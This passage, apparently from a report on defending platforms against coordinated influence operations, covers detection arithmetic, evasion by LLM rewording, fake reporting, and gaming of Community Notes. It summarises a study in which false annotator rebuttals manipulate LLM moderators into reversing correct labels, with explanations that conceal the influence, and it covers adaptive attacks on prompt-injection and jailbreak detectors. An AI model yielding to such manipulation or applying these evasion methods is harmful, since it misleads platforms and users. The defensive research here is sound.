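A network of 20 accounts that all post the same four links, plus six that each account chooses itself, adds 190 pairs. A threshold of four shared links catches all 190, along with the 52 innocent pairs. A threshold of five removes the innocent pairs but keeps only about seven of the network's pairs, those that happen to have an extra link in common.

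A platform can use a threshold of three if it acts only on clusters, even though the network's 190 pairs are mixed with 4,200 innocent ones. The innocent ties are scattered, so chance would produce only about 20 sets of three accounts in which every account is tied to the other two, and almost certainly no such set of four. The network forms a set of 20.

### Why real users match more often

People share popular links rather than choosing at random, and the same recommendation system may have shown those links to all of them. Suppose each account takes five of its ten links from the day's 20 top stories and the other five from the remaining 980.

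| Links in common, at least | Innocent pairs, all links equally popular | Innocent pairs, half of each list from the top stories |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,200 | 4 million |
| 4 | 52 | 330,000 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 130 |

The threshold that left fewer than one innocent pair now leaves 10,000. It would have to rise to seven to leave fewer than one again, and an operator could easily stay below seven.

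Giving more weight to links that fewer accounts share solves much of this problem. About 2,500 accounts share each top story, which gives it a weight of 1.4, and about 51 share each of the other links, which gives those a weight of 5.3. Two accounts that share only the five top stories have a similarity of 0.06, compared with 0.56 for two that share three of the other links.

The formula doesn't help with small communities, and may make things worse. If 40 parents share their school's fundraising page, a local news item and a petition about a road crossing, it treats all three links as rare and ties the parents closely together. A fair test compares suspected accounts with people who have similar interests. Di Marco and colleagues used a collection of state-backed campaigns that has this kind of control group, made up of users who posted under the same hashtags at the same time but had no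 known part in the operation.

### What rewording does to detection

Copying posts was the cheapest way to run many accounts, but it left obvious traces. A language model can now reword or translate each post for almost nothing. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how much this weakens detection by adding artificial campaigns to real data from 195 public Telegram channels about the war in Gaza and the war between Israel and Iran.

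Each campaign had five, ten or 20 channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel, imitating the voice of a real channel, and added either one or four posts that pushed the campaign's message. All the messages were fictional, such as a claim that an invented relief group was diverting aid. The researchers tested five detectors on 20 kinds of campaign, running each kind three times.

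The scores below show how often a detector ranks a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector compares | Where it works | What defeats or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts: 1.00 | Rewording: 0.36–0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link: 1.00 | Leaving out the link: no useful signal |
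| Posts in the same two-minute periods | Posting within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Spreading posts over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words within six hours | Reworded posts that name an invented group: 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims with no distinctive name: 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

An operator with a language model can defeat the first three detectors at no cost. The last one, which compares numerical representations of what posts mean, still found every campaign that posted four times a day, including those in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

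Its respectable scores against quiet campaigns are misleading. A score of 0.94 means that, on average, a campaign channel is ranked less suspicious than 6% of ordinary channels, or roughly 12 of the 195 or so in the data. A reviewer who checked the ten channels ranked most suspicious would find, on average, one from the campaign at a score of 0.94 and usually none at 0.87. On a platform with ten million accounts, the same 6% would be 600,000 accounts.

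Lowering the threshold to catch quiet campaigns wrongly flags some groups more than others. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels. These included 30% of the ordinary channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis labelled "alternative geopolitics", 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the Israeli ones. The bias depends on the detector. The one that compared words flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, though this figure is rough because the data included only eight Israeli channels. Both detectors mostly flagged channels that relay the same news agencies or official sources.

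### Signals that are harder to change

The method works with any trace that accounts leave, so a platform doesn't have to rely on the wording of posts. A trace is more useful if it is harder for an operator to hide.

Targets are probably the most durable signal. A network exists to promote or attack somebody, so its accounts have to keep reposting, replying to or following the same people. An operator can spread the accounts over more targets, but each target then gets less amplification.

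Posting times can reveal coordination even when each account words its posts differently, though the Telegram experiment shows how easily an operator can stagger posts over a few hours. Longer-term patterns take more effort to disguise. For example, accounts supposedly spread across the United States may all go quiet during the same foreign holiday, or several may become active in the same month after years of silence.

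Account histories can show a common origin too. The platform can check when each account was created, how its owner verified it, and whether its language or subject changed abruptly. An operator who buys old accounts avoids a burst of new registrations, but the accounts' language or subject can change abruptly after the sale.

Only the platform can see most of the infrastructure, such as devices, network addresses, phone numbers and payment cards. A VPN hides a network address fairly well by routing traffic through another location, but the platform may still link accounts that one operator runs from a single device. Automation also leaves traces, since code that logs in to hundreds of accounts may do so in the same order or at the same intervals. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one operation asked ChatGPT for code to automate its logins and manage interactions across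 several platforms. A network with hundreds of accounts also has many chances to make a mistake, as the earlier arithmetic on exposure showed.

Combining unrelated signals is more reliable than using one. If one innocent pair in 10,000 matches on targets and one in 10,000 matches on creation date, and the two are independent, only one in 100 million matches on both. Since 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, that is an average of half a pair. But the signals may not be independent. When a singer announces a tour, for example, many fans join on the same day and reply to the same account.

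### Networks run by language models

LLMs can write an account's posts and also decide what the account does. Orlando and colleagues simulated this on a social network of 50 users, all played by Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election.

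The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the campaign agents had a common goal but didn't know who their teammates were. In the second, they also knew their teammates' names. In the third, they reviewed results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared strategy. The researchers ran each arrangement three times, for 50 rounds each time.

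| Measure | Common goal only | Known teammates | Shared strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | |
| Reposts by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that agents who knew their teammates' names coordinated almost as much as agents who planned together. They write that the agents had no explicit guidelines for coordinating. However, according to their appendix, the prompt that lists the teammates also contains "explicit instructions for coordination", so some of the increase in coordination may come from agents following those instructions.

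The first column, where the agents didn't know about each other, is more interesting for a defender. These agents were already far more alike than ordinary users, and 82% of their reposts were of teammates' posts, compared with about 18% if they had chosen accounts at random. Sharing a model and a goal was enough to create a visible cluster. A platform can therefore find such a network without any evidence that its accounts communicate, but finding a cluster doesn't prove that they do.

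The comparison probably makes detection look easier than it is. All ten campaign agents supported one candidate, while the ordinary users were divided between two camps, which lowers the ordinary users' average similarity. Comparing the campaign agents only with ordinary users who supported the same candidate would have been a harder test. The campaign agents also had no instructions to avoid detection.

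In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 80 AI agents argue against the majority view in discussions with 200 simulated people. The share of people opposed rose by 33 percentage points on capitalism, but by only half a point on feminism. In tests on a different topic, five or 20 agents had no detectable effect, and the change appeared only at 40. Those 40 agents were a sixth of the participants, and a network making up that share of a large platform's users would be hard to build and easy to notice. However, in a group of 50 simulated people, a single agent that everyone could see raised the opposing share to 43%, compared with 10% when nobody could see it. If real people respond at all similarly, limiting how widely a platform recommends suspicious accounts may matter more than counting them.

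### What simulations cannot show

The best evidence on how far to trust such simulations comes from Antonakaki and Ioannidis, who built one and compared it with reality. In their "digital twin" of Telegram, a language model simulated 100 channels, each based on a real channel's past posts, while 20 official and state-media channels repeated their real posts.

The twin's daily number of posts about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for the best statistical model. But when war broke out in June 2025, real channels posted about the conflict 10.6 times as much as usual, while simulated channels posted only 2.2 times as much. A simple classifier could also distinguish simulated posts from real ones almost perfectly.

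Then the researchers planted campaigns in the twin, and every detector failed. The detector that had found all the reworded campaigns in the real data scored about 0.6, little better than guessing. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the innocent channels.

This happened partly because the campaign channels published more ordinary posts in the twin, which diluted the signal, but much more because the simulated channels were too alike. By the detector's measure, the typical ordinary channel was about 40 times as similar to others in the twin as in reality, so the whole population looked like a coordinated network. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that channels on real platforms could also become more alike as more people write with LLMs.

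The result is also a reason to doubt the detection rates in other simulations. If all the users run on one model, the simulated crowd may be much less varied than a real one. Adding variety by hand would not solve this, because researchers would then be choosing how hard the test is.

The simulated accounts in both studies of campaign detection lack the private evidence a platform would have, such as phones, payment cards and login records, so the results show only what an outsider could detect from public behaviour. The planted Telegram channels had two weeks of history, while real operators often use accounts that are years old. Simulated readers also can't show how many real people a campaign would persuade.

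In the twin, some ordinary channels that saw a campaign's claims began to repeat them in their own words, and the detector then flagged many of these channels as members of the campaign. They made up about a sixth of the innocent channels it flagged in the runs with a reworded campaign. It is worth checking whether detectors on real platforms also mistake people a campaign has persuaded for its members.

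### Two sets of operations exposed in October 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* is named after their main tactic of speaking through journalists and a research body that seemed independent.

The Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published was the employees' own research. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

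The operators' internal reports exposed them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that they mainly used ChatGPT to write these reports for an unidentified superior. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says the reports provided information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia. A social platform would never have seen this evidence, which came from the company whose model the operators used. A platform can act on such a lead only if that company shares it.

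The reports also have to be read sceptically, because OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. But some of the reach was real. The operators described sending a fake official email that told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine and mention Stepan Bandera, a controversial nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. It is the first operation at that level that OpenAI has disrupted.

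The Iranian operators offered editors articles about the conflict between the US and Iran under seven false names. OpenAI traced to them almost 100 articles published in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. They also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2.

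A similarity network would have been most useful against the comments, which were the least successful part of either operation. It would have had little to cluster among seven writers at a dozen outlets, and the center's employees were real people with their own accounts. Such fronts are not unusual. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August the company had already banned a group of Russian accounts that promoted a supposed community of experts in Israel.

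The second case is closer to what similarity networks are designed to find. On 30 October Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, described three sets of accounts on X that were posting about the US midterm elections, some posing as American voters. Graphika's *The #Americans* links them to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China operation.

| Accounts | Followers | What linked them to the operation |
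|---|---|---|
| An account that succeeded one X had removed | 13,700 | Its profile mentioned the old account and told people to follow the new one |
| A conservative persona and four accounts that amplified it | 14,700 for the persona | The four had previously posted typical Spamouflage material |
| A Philippine culture account, dormant from 2022 to 2024 | Over 200,000 | A sudden change of subject, and amplification by known pro-China accounts |

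All three sets contained full-width punctuation, the wide marks that a Chinese-language keyboard can produce when someone types in English. A platform that keeps only normalised text loses this clue. An operator who has an LLM tidy the text will probably remove the marks too, so their absence means little.

Political inconsistency was another clue. The Philippine account had posted both for and against Donald Trump and had supported the American Communist Party, though each of these posts would be ordinary on its own.

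The follower counts overstate the accounts' reach. People who followed a page about Philippine culture hadn't chosen to read about American elections, and most engagement came from accounts within the networks. Only the first account regularly got responses from real users. Graphika still considers the Philippine account valuable to the operators because it gave them an audience most of their personas lack.

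### How much difference AI makes to reach

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but considers it an open question whether the campaigns change public opinion. The October cases fit that assessment. AI helped the Iranian operators write English that editors were willing to publish, but hardly anyone answered the comments it helped them write.

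Nimmo had similarly told KQED in 2024 that AI lets operators produce more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, which is distribution. OpenAI can now compare 30 exposed operations, and it finds that those that get material into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts.

Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had limited influence on how posts spread during the 2019 British election. But in data on state-backed campaigns that a platform had taken down, several networks were at least as well placed to spread posts as the most central accounts. The second result comes from a model in which each repost tie is equally likely to pass a message on, so it measures the accounts' position in the network, not whether anyone believed them.

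A platform should estimate how many people outside a cluster see its posts before deciding how urgently to investigate it. Two hundred accounts that repost only each other are less urgent than one hijacked account with a real audience.

### Open coordination and deception

Activists, fans and diaspora groups often coordinate, and the detectors described above will flag them. Suppose a fan club asks 5,000 members to post a link to a new song at six o'clock, with the same hashtag and a suggested caption. Their posts will match in text, link and timing, and will form a larger, denser cluster in a similarity network than most covert operations do. Other groups post similar content without anyone organising it, because people who share an identity or a strong emotion often react to an event in the same way.

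Coordination is deceptive when it misleads people about who is speaking or how many people are involved. The fan club's campaign isn't deceptive, because its request is public and each account belongs to a fan. If the club's manager posted from 300 invented accounts, the posts could be identical to the members', but they would give a false impression of support. A company that pays people to pose as spontaneous admirers also creates a false impression, even though each of them is real.

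| What the network shows | Possible innocent explanation | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identical posts within minutes | An organiser gave supporters a text to post | Whether the request was open, and whether the accounts have separate histories |
| Logins from one device or address | A family, a student residence or a shared VPN | Whether one person is switching between the accounts |
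| Many accounts created in one week | A concert, a protest or a war brought in new users | Whether the accounts later develop different contacts and interests |
| Reposts that stay within the group | A small club whose posts interest only its members | Whether the members claim to be unconnected |

A group that openly organises harassment or false reporting still breaks the rules, but the platform can judge the group's actions without proving that anyone is lying about who they are.

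A false name is weak evidence of deception. Someone who criticises a government from abroad may use a pseudonym to protect relatives at home, and members of a diaspora group may keep their membership secret for the same reason. They are hiding who they are, but each still posts as only one person. Someone who invents ten exiles, however, misleads readers about how many people hold the view.

Operators also often pose as members of diaspora groups. OpenAI's June report describes operators who invented both US-based and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. A platform can't exempt such groups from investigation, but many of the clues investigators look for would also fit real immigrants. A Chinese American with a Chinese keyboard may type full-width punctuation, follow Chinese media and be online when relatives in China are awake. Investigators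 who know the community are more likely to recognise which of these habits are ordinary.

Even a proven operation includes people who aren't deceiving anyone. The researchers who worked for the Russian front in Latin America seem to have acted in good faith, and readers who repeat a network's claims may sincerely believe them. Before removing an account, the platform should have evidence that the operator controls it or that its owner knowingly takes part in the deception. Agreeing with the campaign or appearing in the cluster isn't enough. The platform can leave real people's posts up and still remove their false popularity by ignoring the fake accounts' likes and reposts when it decides what to recommend.

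## Protecting reports, appeals and reviewer feedback

Fake accounts that a platform has not yet found can also report other people's posts, appeal when the platform removes their own, and rate the notes that users write to correct misleading posts. The platform depends on reports, appeals and ratings to find its AI moderator's mistakes, so it tends to trust them.

### Mass false reporting

In the best-documented case, Meta announced in December 2021 that it had removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Gleicher (2021) writes in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that the operators filed hundreds and in some cases thousands of complaints, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. Moderators looking only for fake personas would therefore have missed much of the network.

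Many operators also ran fake accounts that posed as their targets, then reported the real accounts as fake. Impersonation was among the most common complaints, according to Meta's full report, as reproduced in *Incident I00082*. The democracy activist Nguyen Van Dai, one of the targets, says in Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government* that attackers had got his account suspended five times that year, for about a month each time. Pearson notes in *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists* that Meta had already taken down a separate Vietnamese group in July for organising reports against posts its members disliked, but that removal had not ended the practice.

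Some criminals file false copyright complaints against Instagram users and charge them to withdraw the complaints, according to a BBC investigation summarised in *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (Bradbury, 2026). Meta doesn't verify complaints when it receives them, and repeated complaints can get an account suspended. After several complaints from a single email address, the owner of a history account paid $50 in cryptocurrency because he expected Meta to take weeks to resolve them. The scammers immediately targeted him again. Bitdefender's *Instagram creators hit by ransom demands* mentions another demand, for $900. In an Indian court case, Meta acknowledged that 13 notices against one user were fraudulent.

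### Weighing reports instead of counting them

If a platform automatically removes any post with 20 reports, 60 accounts in one network can get a journalist's permitted post removed by reporting it. A scam advert reported by only six unconnected people stays up.

It could instead weight each report by the share of that person's earlier reports that reviewers upheld, and count linked accounts as one reporter.

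| | Journalist's post | Scam advert |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 60 | 6 |
| Each reporter's past accuracy | 10% | 80% |
| Score weighted by accuracy | 6 | 4.8 |
| Score weighted by accuracy, with linked accounts counted once | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Weighting reports by each reporter's accuracy isn't enough to fix the ranking, because 60 inaccurate reporters still outweigh six accurate ones. The platform also has to use the methods for finding linked accounts to recognise that the 60 aren't independent.

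An attacker can prepare for this system by building up a good record. Sixty new accounts could each report ten pieces of obvious spam, which the attacker could even post from throwaway accounts. At ten seconds per report, the reporting would take 100 minutes in total, and every account would then have a perfect record. If the platform links all sixty accounts, their joint score against the journalist is still only 1. If it finds only some of the links and mistakes the network for ten unconnected groups, the score is 10, about twice that of the scam advert.

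Platforms can make a good record harder to earn by giving credit only for violations that the AI moderator missed, and by keeping separate records for each policy, since reliably spotting spam doesn't show that someone can judge harassment. Account age is a weaker safeguard because attackers can stockpile accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that the company believes someone was probably storing for later use as "pre-aged inventory".

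Moderation errors also distort a reporter's accuracy record. If reviewers don't recognise a coded slur, people who correctly report it will lose influence, and they may be the people the slur targets. The platform should therefore calculate reporters' accuracy from a sample of reports that knowledgeable reviewers have checked carefully, rather than from all routine decisions.

Evidence that most reporters are honest is weaker than it may look. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that Yahoo Answers users who filed more reports also had more reports upheld, and concluded that people generally weren't abusing the system. But that correlation would be perfect even if exactly half of each user's reports were wrong.

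For most violations, a report score should decide only how soon someone looks at a post. The verdict should depend on the post itself.

### Talking a model out of a correct decision

A second review is useful only if the moderator doesn't simply adopt the opinion of whoever asked for it. Lu, Liu and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with false objections that seemed to come from human annotators (*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*).

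In the first stage of the test, the model reads a text and labels it hateful or normal. In the second, it receives the text again with its own label and a rebuttal, then gives a final label. The rebuttal always argues for the wrong answer. The texts came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which contains 44,671 social media posts involving stereotypes and bias, and the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC), which has 19,133 texts and emphasises hate that depends on context.

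Lu and colleagues used four kinds of rebuttal. A direct rebuttal is a claim that the label is wrong, with little reason given. A boundary rebuttal makes the standard for what counts as hateful stricter or looser. A rationale rebuttal misinterprets the particular text, for example by explaining an insult as humour. The fourth kind combines a changed standard with a false interpretation. Linguists designed the standards. GPT-5.1 drafted the interpretations, and people checked them.

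The table shows accuracy on SBIC, with hateful and normal texts given equal weight.

| Model | Before rebuttal | Direct | Rationale | Boundary | Boundary and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 81% | 71% | 72% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85% | 65% | 61% | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 52% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78% | 74% | 47% | 67% | 45% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini were almost equally accurate before the attacks, but Gemini lost about twice as much accuracy under its worst attack. A platform that compared only their ordinary accuracy would have missed this difference. Both models are several releases old, so the ranking may no longer hold.

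A second rebuttal of a different kind reduced accuracy further, by an average of 18% for GPT-5.1 and 30% for Qwen. Neutrally asking the model to reassess didn't restore accuracy, and GPT-5.1's fell by another 9–14%, perhaps because being asked again suggests that the last answer was wrong.

The models' explanations didn't reliably reveal manipulation either. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to explain its final labels after boundary rebuttals on IHC, about a third of the explanations reinterpreted the text with no mention that the rebuttal had changed anything. To a human reviewer, these would look like ordinary judgments.

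### Smearing was usually easier

Most of the models were more likely to change their labels when a rebuttal called normal text hateful (smearing) than when it called hateful text normal (whitewashing). Across Qwen and Gemma on SBIC, smearing reversed 57% of initially correct labels, and whitewashing reversed 21%. Llama 3.1 8B was more susceptible to whitewashing.

A model's ordinary errors don't reliably predict which way a rebuttal will shift its labels. Before any rebuttal, Gemma recognised 91% of the normal texts in SBIC but only 65% of the hateful ones, so it seemed biased towards labelling texts as normal. Under the combined rebuttal, its accuracy fell to 30% on normal texts but only to 60% on hateful ones.

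Lu and colleagues report that rebuttals consistently reduce most models' accuracy more on one class of text, either hateful or normal, but GPT-5.1 is an exception. On SBIC, boundary rebuttals cut its accuracy from 78% to 60% on hateful texts and only from 90% to 84% on normal texts. On IHC, these rebuttals reduced accuracy more on normal texts. A platform has to measure the effect on both violating and permitted content under its own policies.

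The direction of the argument also affects which channel needs more protection. On this evidence, most models would be more vulnerable to dishonest reports that a post breaks the rules than to dishonest appeals against its removal, though Gemini's accuracy on hateful texts fell from 89% to 54% under the most effective attack against it. The study's rebuttals also appeared to come from annotators, and a model may give less weight to the same argument from the post's author.

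That last possibility matters because models now handle appeals too. Meta planned to keep people deciding appeals of disabled accounts, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that users who appealed a wrongful ban often dealt only with more AI.

### What defensive prompts recovered

Lu and colleagues tested three defences against the combined rebuttal, but only on Qwen and Gemma. One added an opposing annotator's argument for the correct label before the false rebuttal. The other two were instructions given after the model had changed its answer, one to reconsider and one to judge the text afresh without relying on the feedback. The figures below are for SBIC.

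| Condition | Qwen, overall | Qwen, hateful texts | Qwen, normal texts | Gemma, overall | Gemma, hateful texts | Gemma, normal texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rebuttal | 76% | 85% | 67% | 78% | 65% | 91% |
| After rebuttal | 22% | 38% | 6% | 47% | 64% | 30% |
| Opposing message added | 54% | 100% | 8% | 61% | 99% | 24% |
| Told to reconsider | 28% | 35% | 21% | 50% | 65% | 35% |
| Told to judge independently | 44% | 42% | 47% | 50% | 65% | 34% |

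The opposing message had the best overall scores, but it made both models label almost every text hateful. A program that labelled every text hateful would score 50% here. The message also relied on the researchers knowing the correct label, which a platform doesn't know.

The instruction to judge independently helped Qwen return to correct judgments on many of the normal texts without making it worse on hateful ones, but it barely helped Gemma. In all three cases, the false rebuttal was still in the conversation when the model made its final decision.

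### Notes that need agreement across viewpoints

X, Meta, TikTok and Google also ask contributors to write short notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X and Meta decide which notes appear using a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree. A simple majority vote would let the largest faction decide.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out how it works. The algorithm predicts each rating as

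rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Ratings run from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful". The algorithm estimates all the other values from past ratings, so two people who keep disagreeing end up with different viewpoint scores. X publishes a note only if its quality score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40.

Suppose 90 raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 call a note helpful, and ten with a viewpoint of +0.5 call it unhelpful. The average rating is 0.9. But a straight line through the two groups' ratings passes through 0.5 at viewpoint zero. If the overall average and the raters' leniency account for 0.3 of that, the note's quality is only 0.2, and it stays hidden. If the ten dissenters had also found it helpful, the line would be flat at 1 and the quality would be 0.7. (The real algorithm also pulls its estimates towards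 zero, which this example leaves out.)

An attacker therefore needs accounts that seem to disagree. Since the algorithm infers viewpoints from rating histories, the accounts can first rate other notes as people with different politics would, then all support the same target note. In a simulation by Selvam and colleagues, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes received viewpoint scores between −0.4 and 0.4.

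In the study, fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median quality over the threshold if the added accounts could have viewpoints anywhere from −1 to 1. With the range that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure was 7.0%. Most of the vulnerable notes were close to the median. Among the lowest quarter of notes, the attack worked on 1% at most, and it never worked on notes that raters had clearly rejected.

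Ten accounts with verified phone numbers would cost about $30 a month, and the ratings about 50 cents. This estimate covers only the core algorithm. X, which employs four of the study's authors, also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. These checks make it harder to reuse a set of accounts. Requiring support from both sides adds little protection, because the accounts have already taken positions on both sides.

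X added another defence in response to this work. X now asks some contributors to rate particular notes, calculates a second score from those ratings alone, and withholds a note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask, so if X asked 1% of accounts, the attacker would need about 100 times as many. That would raise the cost of one note from $30 to roughly $3,000.

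This filter can only withhold notes, so it can't restore a good note that hostile raters have voted down. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that raters who rejected helpful notes only when they had a particular political slant could suppress those notes without affecting others. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters were enough for targeted suppression. That is far more people than it takes to get one borderline note published, and the platform can watch for a drop in published notes from one political side.

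*Needs More Ratings* proposes publishing a new note when it relies on evidence that the algorithm has previously accepted. Good notes would then need fewer new ratings, but a bad note that the algorithm had accepted could also become a precedent.

### False labels in later training

When a platform trains its next model on past decisions, as Meta has done with appeal decisions, a wrong decision about one post can lead the model to misjudge later ones.

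In a hypothetical set of 100,000 training examples, 200 contain a particular protest slogan. A reporting campaign gets 120 of these posts wrongly removed, and the platform stores them as violations. Only 0.12% of all labels are now false, so a general quality check would probably miss them. But 60% of the examples containing the slogan are labeled as violations, and the next model may learn to remove posts containing it even when nobody reports them.

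An LLM that wrongly reverses its verdict after a rebuttal can cause the same problem. The reversal looks like a corrected mistake, which is the kind of example a training team particularly wants.

Meta says in its threat report that it filters content from known influence operations out of its training data. This doesn't remove false labels on genuine posts or content from operations Meta hasn't found. A platform should record which reports, appeals and reviewers led to each label, so that it can delete or recheck the affected labels after it exposes a network. It also shouldn't treat a removal as correct just because nobody appealed. Before training, it can have several reviewers independently label a sample of posts for each topic or phrase whose violation rate has changed suddenly.

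### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh judgment that does not see the rebuttal | Persuasion by confident argument | The model may repeat an honest mistake |
| Evidence in place of assertion | Claims that nobody can check | Forged evidence, and honest users who have none |
| A human decision on reversals | A model changing its verdict because someone objected | Reviewers' own errors, and appeals that the model wrongly rejects |
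| Limits on repeat false reporters | Repeated abuse from one account or address | Networks that use each account only once |

Judging the post again in a new conversation completely removes the influence of a false rebuttal. But the same model given the same post will usually return the same label, including in the 16% of SBIC cases that GPT-5.1 got wrong before any rebuttal. An honest appeal should be able to correct those errors, so the platform also needs to use a different model or add facts it has checked.

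Many appeals contain such a fact. When someone claims that an account is impersonating them, the platform can check when both accounts were created and whether either has recently changed its name and photograph. The name history is especially useful. ProPublica describes a man who sold Instagram bans and said he could make a verified account look like his target's, then report the target as the impostor. A platform relying on verification would have favoured the wrong account, but a record of the changes would have exposed the trick. The second model can receive these findings without the claimant's argument. A form with fixed questions is also safer than a free-text box, where people can write instructions to the model.

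Having people decide every reversal is expensive for a large platform. TikTok reinstated an average of about 91,000 videos a day in late 2025, and at one minute each, reviewing those alone would take about 190 eight-hour shifts a day. A platform that can't afford this could start with reversals that would suspend an account and those in the direction where its model is weaker. It should also have people check a sample of rejected appeals, because a model that rejects every appeal would produce no reversals to review.

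The European Union's Digital Services Act makes parts of these safeguards compulsory. Article 20 requires online platforms to offer a free internal appeal for at least six months after a moderation decision. Platforms may not decide these appeals solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. People whose reports the platform rejected can also appeal, so a dishonest reporter can keep arguing for a removal.

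Article 23 requires platforms to suspend, for a reasonable period and after a warning, the processing of notices and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must consider how many unfounded submissions someone has made, what share of their total these are, how serious the abuse is and, where possible, what they intended. Considering the share helps platforms avoid treating someone who made 20 mistakes in 1,000 reports like someone who was wrong 20 times out of 20. Small companies are generally exempt from both articles.

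Article 23 works better against the scammer who keeps writing from one email address than against a network. If 1,000 accounts each file one false notice, no single account files them frequently. The platform has to show that the accounts are connected before it can treat their notices as one person's repeated abuse. Article 23 also covers only notices about illegal content and complaints through the internal appeal system. For reports that a post breaks the platform's own rules, the platform has to write a similar limit into its terms.

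## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

The simplest way to test a defence is to run a list of known attacks against it and count how many get through. But those attacks all existed before the test, and the developers may have built the defence with them in mind. A real attacker whose post fails will write a different one.

### Why old attacks overstate safety

Attackers can escape a defence built on old examples even without trying to adapt. In *Weak Links in LinkedIn*, Gulati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested fake-profile detectors that missed 6–7% of the fakes written by people but 42–52% of those written by GPT models.

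Public test sets can also overlap with a model's training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared models that screen prompts for harm. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, correctly classified 91% of 1,300 public prompts but only 34% of 145 prompts written for the study. Another model's accuracy fell by only six points, so the new prompts weren't simply too hard.

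*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) traces a gap between two benchmark scores directly to the training data of PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector. That data included 1,116 complete inputs from a benchmark called BIPIA. When allowed to flag 1% of harmless inputs, PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA but 2% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use email, calendar and banking tools. Across 15 detectors, the rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated.

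A detector's false alarm rate also depends on the kind of text it checks. Another detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30% of harmless outputs from AgentDojo's tools. A platform therefore has to test a detector on the platform's own posts, profiles and comments. Testing against an old list of attacks is still worthwhile, because a defence that fails is certainly weak.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

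*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) reports attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its own safety rules. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers used four kinds of attack and chose the ones they expected to work best against each defence:

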